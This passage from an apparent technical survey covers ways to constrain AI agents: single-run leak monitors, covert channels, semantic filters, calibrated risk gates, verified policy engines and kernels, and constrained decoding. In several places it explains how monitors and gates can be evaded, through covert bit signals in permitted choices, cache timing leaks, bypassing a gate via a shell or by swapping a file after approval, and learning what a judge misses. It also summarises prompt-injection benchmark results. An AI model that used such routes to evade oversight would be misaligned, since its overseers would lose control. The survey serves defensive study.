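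The theorem on single runs concerns monitors that never raise a false alarm. Most operators would tolerate a few, and leaks often make some outputs more likely than others. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, therefore asks how accurate a monitor can be if it sees only one run. Xu measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves. Guessing gives 50%. For any monitor of a single run,

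balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

TV is the total variation distance between clean and leaking runs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of traces in the two kinds of run. It is 0 if every trace is equally likely in both and 1 if no trace can occur in both. For example, if an assistant always offers either slot 10 or slot 11, and offers slot 11 in 40% of clean runs and 60% of leaking runs, TV is 0.2. If clean and leaking runs are equally likely, no monitor of single runs can then classify them with more than 60% accuracy.

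Xu tested nine language models as monitors of a simulated service that holds personal data for several customers. Each model had to decide whether an answer contained the user's own data or another customer's. In one version, a coin toss determined which of two equally plausible values belonged to the user, so TV was 0, and all nine models performed at chance. In another, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program detected every such leak, but the models averaged 60.9%. In a further test, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may come closer to the bound, but no model can exceed it.

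Xu also tested what helps when a single run contains no evidence. The figures below are averages over six to nine models.

| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run, and instructions to imagine a second and compare them | 50.4% |
| The user's correct value, but no rule for comparing | 68.2% |
| A real second run with other customers' data changed, and a rule for comparing | 90.0% |
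| The user's correct value, and a rule for comparing | 100% |

Having the models imagine the second run did not help because their guesses matched the real run only 1.2% of the time. A monitor needs a real second run to compare against and a clear rule for the comparison.

Comparison is harder when an agent behaves randomly, as language models usually do. An assistant that picks between slots 10 and 11 at random will often give different answers to the same request, so the operator can't infer anything from a difference between two answers and has to compare frequencies instead. Xu proves that detecting a difference in frequency of size ε takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². Detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in how often the assistant offers slot 11 takes on the order of 100 runs under each condition, and a one-point difference takes on the order of 10,000. Pandey and colleagues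 prove that no finite number of runs can establish with certainty that a random agent's output is independent of a secret.

The operator must also decide which parts of the output to compare. In Xu's experiments, monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean runs, because the wording varied for harmless reasons. Similarly, a monitor that compared only the slots an assistant offers would miss a signal in its choice of greeting.

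### Signals in permitted choices

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the program cannot write files or send messages, its owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it is meant to carry information. He used the term covert channel only for effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

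A choice among *n* permitted options can carry log₂ *n* bits, so an assistant that may offer any one of eight free slots can send three bits with each proposal. A recipient who knows the code can read each offer as a number from 0 to 7. If the assistant offers three of the eight slots in an order it chooses, there are 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible proposals, or about 8.4 bits. Grammars, types and allowlists do not prevent this, because all these proposals are valid.

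Limiting the number of proposals makes some thefts impractical. If each proposal leaks three bits, a 128-bit encryption key takes 43 proposals to leak and a one-megabyte file takes about 2.7 million. Leaking a large model's weights is infeasible. But revealing whether the user has a confidential interview takes only one bit, as does sending a prearranged signal to another copy of the model.

Lampson's complete solution, which he called masking, is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into such a channel. He compared it to a purchase order, where the customer works out the bill from published prices and the supplier can only accept or reject the order. For the scheduling assistant, an ordinary program could select the earliest free slot, and the model would decide only whether to send the proposal. A gate can check this rule within a single run, and the rule guarantees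 that the offered slot does not depend on the hidden reason. The user gives up the assistant's judgement about which time is best, and the decision whether to send anything can still carry one bit of information.

Lampson also suggested a less demanding alternative: limit a channel's capacity and accept some leakage. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, takes this approach. It lists four remaining channels: the timing of requests, the length of outputs, whether the agent calls an interface, and its choice among legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings. To narrow them, the system would send requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes, limit request rates, and require fixed templates for the most sensitive tasks. The paper acknowledges that such channels "cannot be completely eliminated".

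### Rules about meaning

Fixed templates are too restrictive for an assistant that writes ordinary emails. Once it can write free text, many of the rules people want depend on semantic predicates, such as whether a message contains personal information or false statements, or is manipulative.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish rules about meaning from syntactic rules, such as a ban on a fixed list of words. They give two arguments that no filter can enforce rules about meaning in general. The first concerns text that describes a program. It uses Rice's theorem, which extends the limit that Franco and Gershenson describe for dangerous programs to almost every rule about what a program does. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that detecting malware is still very hard in practice.

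Their second argument also covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, and that the user may be able to decode the result. It therefore requires a filter to treat an encoded message like the original. Suppose that the filter permits the message *x* and forbids the message *y*. Some reversible code turns *y* into *x*, so *x* could be *y* in code, and the filter has to forbid *x* too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted message, so a filter that meets the requirement must forbid everything or permit everything.

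This is a worst-case result with a demanding definition of success, under which "See you at 11" is forbidden if any recipient might have a code that gives those words a harmful meaning. That standard makes sense if the model and the recipient may be cooperating, and the theorem is then a strong reason not to rely on a filter. The theorem is a much weaker objection to a filter meant to catch mistakes, because an assistant that accidentally pastes a phone number into the wrong email has not encoded it.

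Glukhov and colleagues identify one setting in which a filter could work, where the model may return only outputs its provider has approved in advance. Even then, the provider would have to check combinations of outputs, because a sequence built from just two approved messages can encode any information, one bit at a time. They conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use measures such as access control, which stops an assistant from encoding the contents of a payroll file, for example, by never giving it access to the file.

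### What a fallible judge costs

If an assistant needs both private data and free text, its gate has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Ray models the judge as a program that gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. The judge can miss a violation or cause a false block by scoring a harmless action too high. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

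Ray proves that for any fixed information about a single action, each miss rate has a minimum possible false-block rate. The rule that achieves this minimum compares how likely the information would be if the action were a violation with how likely it would be if the action were harmless. Combining judges or adding processing cannot improve on this rule if they all use the same information. In one of Ray's simulations, an artificial judge's scores follow two bell curves, one for harmless actions and one for violations, with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that misses 10% of violations blocks about 11% of harmless actions, and one that misses 1% blocks about 43%.

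More information can allow a better trade-off. Ray constructed 123 pairs of cases in which the proposed tool call and all the text were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge given only the call cannot do better than chance. Given the context as well, a seven-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorised case as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for a three-billion-parameter judge was 56.1%.

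Even small miss rates add up over a long run. If an agent proposes a violation at each of *H* steps, and the judge misses each one independently with probability *b*, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *b*)^*H*.

If an agent proposes a violation at each of 100 steps, and each violation has an independent 1% chance of being missed, the risk that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that risk below 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.05%. If each proposal has only a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, the risk at a 1% miss rate falls from 63% to about 10%.

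The risk depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. If they all had the same cause, so that the judge missed every violation in 1% of runs and none in the rest, the risk would stay at 1% however long the run. But an agent that can try again after each refusal may learn what the judge misses, which the formula does not account for. Adversarial wording also weakens such judges, and in Ray's tests it clearly raised the miss rates of eight out of eleven.

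Operators can set the threshold using a sample of known violations. Ray shows that this can guarantee a chosen limit on the average risk, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as the violations in deployment resemble those in the sample. If the sample is small, however, the only threshold that meets the limit may block everything. This happened with all 23 judges that Ray tested at a 5% limit, because each calibration used only about half of 35 example violations. Ray's basic method divides the permitted risk by the number of steps, so limiting the risk to 5% over 100 steps takes at least 1,999 example violations before the gate can allow anything. Calibrating on complete runs avoids the division, but those runs must then resemble the ones in deployment.

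No test on a fixed list of actions can determine how a gate will perform, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray proves this with two hypothetical agents that behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the judge. After a block, the first agent proposes nothing harmful, but the second may propose a new violation. Preventing all violations therefore requires more blocking for the second agent, but no data from runs without a gate can distinguish the two.

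Ray therefore also tested gates on a working agent, a small Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that contain text planted to hijack the agent. The agent ran 949 episodes under each condition.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
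| Lighter gate | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Stricter gate | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but it did so by blocking more than three-quarters of what the agent tried to do. The 389 pairs of tasks mentioned earlier were a test of the lighter gate, whose effect across all the tasks was not statistically significant. On the same tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, and 5 others succeeded only when it was present.

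The harm was clearest on the office tasks. None of the 560 attacks there succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. An operator who counted only successful attacks would have missed this harm. Better judges and more capable agents could achieve a better balance between preventing attacks and completing tasks, and Ray does not present these gates as the best possible.

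## Machine-checked proofs of policy engines and execution environments

An exact rule such as the daily cap needs no fallible judge, so whether it holds depends on ordinary software. The policy engine, the part of a gate that evaluates the rules, must reach the right decision on each request. The execution environment must stop the agent from altering or bypassing the engine. Engineers have proved theorems about both with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical argument.

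### Cedar's formal model and its production code

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets developers write access rules separately from an application's code. The application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which answers "allow" or "deny". An operator of the email assistant could write the revocation rule like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
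when { context.accessRevoked };
```

Here "principal" stands for whoever makes the request, and "context" holds facts that the application supplies with it.

*Cedar* (2024) describes a formal model of the Cedar policy language in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and proofs of important properties of the design. The engine denies any request that no permit rule covers. A forbid rule that applies overrides every permit rule, and the order of the rules makes no difference. If a user revokes email access with a forbid rule, no permit rule that the operator adds later can restore it. Cedar's developers also proved that its validator is sound. The validator checks rules against declared types before deployment, so it can reject a rule that compares an amount with a name. The developers found and fixed four bugs while building the model and working on this proof (*How We Built Cedar*,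 2024).

Applications use a separate engine written in Rust, which has fuller error handling and parsers for various formats. The developers check it against the Lean model with differential random testing. A generator produces random inputs, both programs process them, and any disagreement reveals a fault in one of the two. Where no Lean model exists, they test the Rust code directly against stated properties. They also considered writing a fast engine in Lean and proving it equivalent to the model.

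The theorems therefore apply to the Lean model, and only tests check that the Rust code matches it. Random testing is good evidence that ordinary requests won't trigger a fault, but weaker evidence that an agent searching for unusual inputs won't find one. If one generated input in a billion exposes a disagreement between the model and the code, 100 million tests will miss it about 90% of the time, while an adversary needs to find only one such input. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to match separate code to the model by running the Lean definition itself as the monitor, which adds Lean's compiler and runtime to the trusted computing base.

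Cedar also keeps no record between requests. It can check whether today's total plus a new transfer stays within 500, but the application has to store the total and send it with the request. The proofs cover the engine's decision but not the accuracy of that total.

### Searching for an added permission

A correct policy engine will enforce a policy even if someone has just made it too permissive. This is a particular risk with agents that work for hours and request new permissions along the way, because someone has to review every change. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's network requests against a policy. OpenShell also includes a tool for reviewing policy changes, the policy prover, which checks whether a policy stays within the maximum permissions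 the organisation has set (NVIDIA, 2026). *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the method and points to earlier proofs about access policies at AWS.

The prover uses Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Suppose an operator wants to replace the email assistant's file and network policy. GET requests fetch data from a server, and POST requests submit data, for example to make a payment.

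| Action | Old policy allows | New policy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Paths that begin with /mail/ | Paths that begin with /mail/2026/ |
| Write a file | Paths that begin with /drafts/ | Paths that begin with /drafts/ |
| Contact the bank | GET under bank.example/accounts/ | GET or POST under bank.example/accounts/ |

The containment query asks whether there is an action *x* such that

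new policy allows *x*, and old policy does not allow *x*.

The solver has to consider three cases:

- If *x* reads a file, the first condition requires a path that begins with /mail/2026/, and the second requires a path that does not begin with /mail/. No path meets both conditions.
- If *x* writes a file, the two policies are identical, so the new one cannot allow *x* while the old one forbids it.
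- If *x* contacts the bank, its address must lie under bank.example/accounts/. The old policy allows GET requests there, so *x* must be a POST request. A POST to bank.example/accounts/ana/transfers meets both conditions.

Z3 returns such a POST request as a counterexample, and the reviewer learns that the change might let the assistant move money. The reviewer then limits the last rule to GET and reruns the query. Now all three cases lead to a contradiction, so no such *x* exists, which proves that the new policy adds no permission. Unlike a list of test requests, the proof covers every possible path and address.

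Swapping the two policies in the query reveals permissions that the change removed, such as reading mail from 2025. If neither query has a solution, the policies are equivalent. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier that checks the equivalence of rules written in another language, CEL. The paper's example is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. Shortening this to "in production and port 80, or port 443" opens port 443 everywhere, and the solver can find a request that shows the error.

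*feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (zredlined, 2026), a draft of OpenShell's containment check, shows how much modelling a real policy takes. The check covers network requests, and its variables are the requesting program, host, port, layer, method and path. The layer matters because the supervisor can inspect some traffic but only opens a raw connection for the rest. A program with a raw connection to the bank can send a POST request through it, so a ceiling that allows only inspected GET requests must not count as covering raw connections. *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* explains that ordinary Rust code translates the policy's shorthand, such as preset access levels, before Z3 handles these variables. If that translation differs from the supervisor's interpretation, the solver's proof applies to a different policy from the one the supervisor enforces.

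The draft could not yet model several features, including deny rules, restrictions on query parameters, and controls on tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. If a policy used one of these features, the draft reported it as unsupported and did not approve it. This is less convenient than ignoring the feature, but ignoring it could produce a false proof.

Requiring the new policy to stay within the old one is also too strict when an agent legitimately needs something new, because every useful addition fails that test. The draft therefore includes a second check that scores how much a change adds. An exact address gets a low score, a wildcard gets a higher one, and replacing inspected requests with a raw connection gets a high one. Z3 establishes exactly what the change adds, but the operator has to judge what the scores and the threshold for human review should be.

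Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, reports that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, partly because comparing Cedar policies is decidable. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a sound and complete translation into logic. A query comparing two policies therefore has a solution exactly when the policies treat some request in the model differently. Commercial products use similar methods. For example, AWS Greenlight applies automated reasoning to agents' tool calls, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). Raman also mentions a path to temporal policies, which would depend on the order of events. Ray proved that no general tool can check rules with certain combinations of counters, so designers who add memory to the rules will have to avoid those combinations.

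### Proofs about kernels and hypervisors

A policy engine offers little protection if the agent can overwrite the engine's stored totals. Meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof depends on the software that separates programs. The longest-running proof effort on such software is for seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system core that does little more than divide memory and processor time among programs and pass messages between them).

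seL4's developers proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as a formal specification describes, a property called functional correctness. In some configurations, a further proof extends this to the binary code that the processor runs, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. The seL4 project lists three security theorems that build on these results. Integrity means that a program cannot modify data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information from other programs without authorisation. Availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. The verification firm Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which finishes the set on that architecture, as seL4 announced.

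An operator could run the agent in one compartment and keep the gate, its clock and its stored totals in another. The integrity theorem then guarantees that no code the agent runs can change Ana's total, provided the operator has not given the agent's compartment write access to the gate's. seL4 includes a verified initialiser that sets up access rights from a written description, but the operator must still write that description correctly.

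Confidentiality is a hyperproperty, but a proof can establish it before the system starts by covering every pair of runs. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes the method. The proof considers any two machine states that look the same to one compartment and to every compartment that may send it information. It shows that they still look the same to the first compartment after one more step, and induction extends this to any number of steps. One such proof is 27,756 lines long and took about 51 person-months.

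The theorem holds only if the kernel gives each group of programs a fixed slice of processor time in rotation, as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes, and does not deliver interrupts to the compartments as they arrive, because their arrival would carry information. The theorem does not rule out a leak if a single compartment holds both the payroll file and permission to send email. Some configurations remain unverified, including those that use several processor cores or Intel's virtualisation extensions. An operator who wants to run an agent's ordinary Linux tools on a multicore Intel server would probably need both.

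AWS has applied the same type of proof to commercial cloud servers, where a hypervisor lets several virtual machines share one physical computer. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes a small Rust component that controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through this component, so the isolation proof can focus on it. AWS has proved confidentiality, integrity, functional correctness and the absence of memory errors. The project's first announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines. The component is available on all AWS servers with Graviton5 processors. According to Saidi, the proofs cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

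When the agent and the gate run in separate virtual machines, these proofs support the claim that the agent cannot read or alter the gate's memory. They do not limit what the agent sends over its network connection, so the gate must still control that traffic.

Most agents run in environments with no comparable proof. Moon and Varshney name Bubblewrap, Firecracker, Docker and Podman as production sandboxes that engineers audit but have not formally verified. Bubblewrap, Docker and Podman normally rely on the Linux kernel to separate programs, and Firecracker runs small virtual machines on top of Linux. Audits and long use are evidence that known attacks fail, but they do not cover every sequence of requests a program could make. Moon and Varshney's theorem about the agent's interface depends on one of these sandboxes to contain the agent. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) cites a £3.2 million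 project, led by the University of Surrey with partners in Sheffield and Melbourne, to develop a provably secure sandbox for AI agents.

### Gaps between a proof and a safe assistant

A rule may not express what its author meant, even when a verified engine enforces it on a verified kernel. If the user meant the daily cap to limit the day's total losses, it fails when the agent sends 500 to each of twenty accounts, a total of 10,000, even though every theorem about the engine still holds. A solver could expose the mistake, but only if someone thinks to check whether the day's total can exceed a given sum. OpenShell's containment check is open to the same error because it compares a new policy with a ceiling that a person wrote. seL4's developers still test their verified code to confirm that the specification matches their intentions.

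A tool may also behave differently from its description. Suppose the code behind transfer(to, amount) resends a payment when the bank is slow to reply. The gate approves one transfer of 300 to Ana and adds 300 to her total, but the bank carries out two transfers, and she receives 600. A proof about the tool's code could rule this out, but the operator has less control over the bank's server. The policy in the containment example treats GET requests as harmless because they normally only fetch data. If the bank's server cancels a standing order when it receives a GET request at a certain address, the assistant can change the account with what looks like read-only permission.

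Other effects never reach the gate. An assistant with a shell, an open connection and the bank password in a file can pay Ana without calling transfer. To prevent this, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests running the agent in a container or small virtual machine with no network route except, where necessary, to the model's provider. OpenShell reduces the risk by keeping real credentials outside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor inserts them into a request only after the request has passed its checks, so a connection that avoided the supervisor would reach the bank without a password.

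*Proof-Carrying Contracts* also assumes that the agent cannot influence a running tool. Suppose the agent asks to email a harmless file, and the gate checks and approves it. If the agent can replace the file's contents before the mail tool reads them, the tool sends contents the gate never checked. Freezing the input when the call begins prevents this, for example by giving the mail tool its own copy of the file.

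The proofs still assume that the parts of the system below their model of the machine work correctly. Among these parts, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of boot code, cache management, and the hardware itself. The proofs also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty network card could therefore overwrite Ana's total even though the integrity theorem is correct.

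The kernel's history suggests that these assumptions deserve more attention than the proofs. Since 2009, the seL4 project has recorded no functional correctness defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including boot code and code that relied on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler.

The confidentiality theorem has a known gap, because it covers information that the kernel stores but not information revealed by how long operations take. Suppose that one compartment holds the salary file and another writes the emails. The first can fill the processor's cache, a small fast memory that both use, or leave it alone. The second can tell which by timing its own memory reads, so the first can pass it the salary figure one bit at a time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* works towards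 a proof that the kernel closes such channels by resetting shared hardware whenever it switches between compartments. Software can do this only if the processor gives it a way to reset that hardware. Sison (2026) reports that earlier tests on x86 and Arm processors found many components that software had no instruction to clear, and some that it could not switch off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. On such hardware, an operator can put the two compartments on separate machines. They then no longer share a cache, but they can still pass information through the timing of their messages.

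## Experiments with grammar-restricted and typed outputs

A policy engine receives a tool call after the model has written it, whereas constrained decoding prevents the model from writing certain calls in the first place. Developers mostly use constrained decoding so that other software can parse the output, but it can also stop an agent from calling a tool or restrict an argument to a fixed list of values.

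### How masking works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and ordinary decoding software draws the next token from those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a parser and changes the step as follows:

1. The parser works out where the text so far stands in the grammar, for example at the start of a tool name.
2. It finds every token that could still lead to a complete, valid string.
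3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. It draws a token, and the parser updates its position.

Suppose the email assistant's grammar allows the tools "transfer" and "email" but not "delete", and each name is one token. The model gives "delete" a probability of 0.7, "transfer" 0.2 and "email" 0.1. Masking removes "delete", and dividing the other two probabilities by their total of 0.3 raises "transfer" to about 0.67 and "email" to about 0.33.

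The guarantee follows by induction. The text starts as a prefix of some valid string, each new token keeps it one, and the software lets the text end only when the string is complete. A finished output is therefore valid whatever probabilities the model assigns, even if they favor a command that deletes files. If an output reaches a length limit before it is complete, the guarantee does not apply and the harness has to discard it.

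Masking leads the model to take a permitted action in place of a forbidden one, whereas a gate refuses the forbidden action. The model in the example would most likely have deleted something, but with masking it will most likely move money. To avoid this, the grammar needs an option for doing nothing. Operators will see the discarded probability of 0.7 only if the software logs it, as with a gate's blocked attempts.

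A grammar can distort numbers in a similar way. Suppose Ana has 50 left under her daily cap, and the harness writes that limit into the grammar. Without the limit, the model would output a payment of 100, one digit at a time. The grammar allows "1" and then "10", but not "100", so the number has to end there and Ana receives 10. The payment is within the cap, but the user didn't choose that amount, and the model wouldn't have produced it without the limit. A gate that checked the finished number, used instead of the grammar limit, would have blocked the transfer of 100.

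### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking also changes how often the model chooses each valid output. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.9, or B, with probability 0.1. Only 1% of the model's continuations after A are valid, but all of those after B are. Masking picks A 90% of the time, because A can lead to a valid string. Among the valid strings that the model would produce by itself, however, A's share is

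(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for sampling valid outputs with the same relative frequencies as the unmasked model. The software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would go on to complete a valid string. Masking replaces that chance with 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing the chance exactly is intractable because it depends on everything the model might write next.

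Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a grammar, the model succeeded about 90% of the time. With a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1, its success rate fell to 30%, because it started with 0 about half the time and then had to write 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same example for a model that gives both digits equal probability. The string 00000 should appear in one of every 17 outputs, but masking produces it half the time.

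Discarding invalid outputs and trying again removes the distortion. In the example with A and B, this takes about nine attempts on average, but a long output with a strict grammar can take far too many. Park and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns from earlier samples how much probability each opening loses to invalid endings. Its samples provably converge to the right distribution, but the results were mixed when they drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B. On one programming problem, the algorithm found a correct solution 1,588 times, compared with 12 for ordinary masking. On another, it found one 69 times, compared with 363 for ordinary masking. The first sample is also no better than with ordinary masking, so the method does little for an agent that writes each call once. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model in advance to fit its grammar, which improved masked outputs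 by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks.

The guarantee holds despite the distortion, because every finished output is still valid, but the distortion does affect safety testing. Suppose A begins a harmful but valid call. If a tester runs the model without the mask and discards invalid outputs, 8% of the remaining outputs will be harmful calls. In deployment with the mask, 90% of outputs will be harmful calls. Testers therefore need to use the same grammar and decoding software as the deployed agent.

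### JSON schemas and typed programs

Most tool calls use JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A JSON schema lists the fields and gives each one a type, and it can also restrict a field to certain values or a range. For the assistant's payments, a schema could impose these rules:

```
tool:    "transfer"
to:      one of "plumber", "ana", "ben"
amount:  a whole number from 1 to 500
```

Masking makes valid outputs much more common, but in practice some can still be invalid. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on mathematics, science and logic questions, and asked for answers in four formats. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% overall, from 65.0% to 96.2% for JSON, and from 50.5% to 81.4% for LaTeX, a typesetting language. The paper does not explain the remaining failures, but some outputs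 may have reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before they were complete.

Two of the four commercial models in the same study offered masking only for JSON. A third, GPT-5.4-nano, accepted a grammar for XML, another format with named fields, but its accuracy on mathematics then fell by 59 percentage points. It often produced valid XML with a remark about how to solve the problem in the answer field instead of an answer.

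Masking also works for diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports that one such model, Dream-7B, got 63.9% of function calls right when it always chose the most likely tokens, but only 22.3% when it sampled at random. With constraints, random sampling did nearly as well as choosing the most likely tokens.

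A schema of this kind applies to each call separately. In a program, a line's validity can depend on what earlier lines declared, which the usual kind of grammar cannot express. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) therefore built a decoder that enforces the type rules of a large part of the programming language TypeScript. In their tests, 94% of the errors that stopped generated programs from compiling were type errors, and 6% were syntax errors.

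In an example from Mündler and colleagues, the program has stored a number as num, and the model has just written "parseInt(num". The function parseInt takes text, so the call cannot end there. A grammar would still accept ", 10)" next, and the model CodeLlama 34B wrote that. Their decoder searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds ".toString()", and allows the model to continue with it. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it checks finished programs, not whether an unfinished one can still be completed.

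Mündler and colleagues tested models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of programming problems. When the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, the type rules cut compilation errors by more than half. The number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%, because most programs that compile but give the wrong result have no type errors. The number of working programs rose by 37% on average when the models repaired programs that did not compile.

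### Agent-C and rules about order

The rule that an agent must identify a customer before it opens an order depends on earlier calls, so neither a fixed schema nor a type system of this kind can express it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces such rules as the model generates its output. Rules in Agent-C can require one call to come before or after another, and can refer to arguments, earlier results and stored data. The rule for opening an order requires that an earlier customer lookup succeeded and that this customer owns the order.

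For a model with downloadable weights, Agent-C handles a call in these steps:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and the software checks the type of each argument.
2. Once the call is complete, the software looks up any stored data that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. The solver Z3 checks whether the trace, with this call added, can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule.
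4. If it can, the call runs. If not, the software erases the call back to the tool's name and lets the model try again, with a penalty on the choice that failed.
5. After a fixed number of failures, the software returns an error message instead of a call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C releases. A trace "complies" here if it has some acceptable continuation, much like Ray's good prefixes. Agent-C therefore cannot enforce a liveness property, such as a rule that the agent must eventually close every file it opens. If the model stops without closing one, Agent-C records an error but cannot force the missing call.

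Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. To each group they added 17 tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The safe success rate in the table comes from the ordinary tasks. The last column shows how often the customer achieved the forbidden goal in the added tasks. Each cell gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

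| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks with no violation | Safe success rate | Forbidden goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 5.9% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
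| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

Full compliance with the formal rules already follows from the theorem, so the safe success rates are more informative. They show that the agents could still do useful work under the rules, and that the weakest model gained the most. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence because they come from only 17 tasks. An attack of this kind with a 16% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of failing on all 17.

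The companies behind Claude and GPT-5 do not give users the probabilities of all tokens, so with those models Agent-C has to reject a non-compliant call as a whole and prompt the model again. The theorem covers this version too, because the solver still checks every call before it runs. Kamath and colleagues compared both versions on Qwen3-8B. Both complied fully, but the version that controls decoding had a safe success rate of 42.1% on the shop tasks, against 36.5% for the other. It also discarded about 18 tokens per turn instead of 257. The safety guarantee comes from the solver's check, and control over decoding mainly reduces the number of discarded tokens and somewhat raises the success rate.

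One of the shop's formal rules is looser than the written policy it represents. The written policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The formal rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". A refund to a stranger's gift card therefore satisfies the rule, and would go through unless the refund tool itself checks who owns the card.

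### Costs in speed and reasoning

The time that constraints add varies widely. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding made small models 3.6 to 8.2 times slower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but no slower on a harder set. Better software can remove some of the added time. The method in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) prepares a grammar about 18 times faster than existing methods, with no loss of speed during generation.

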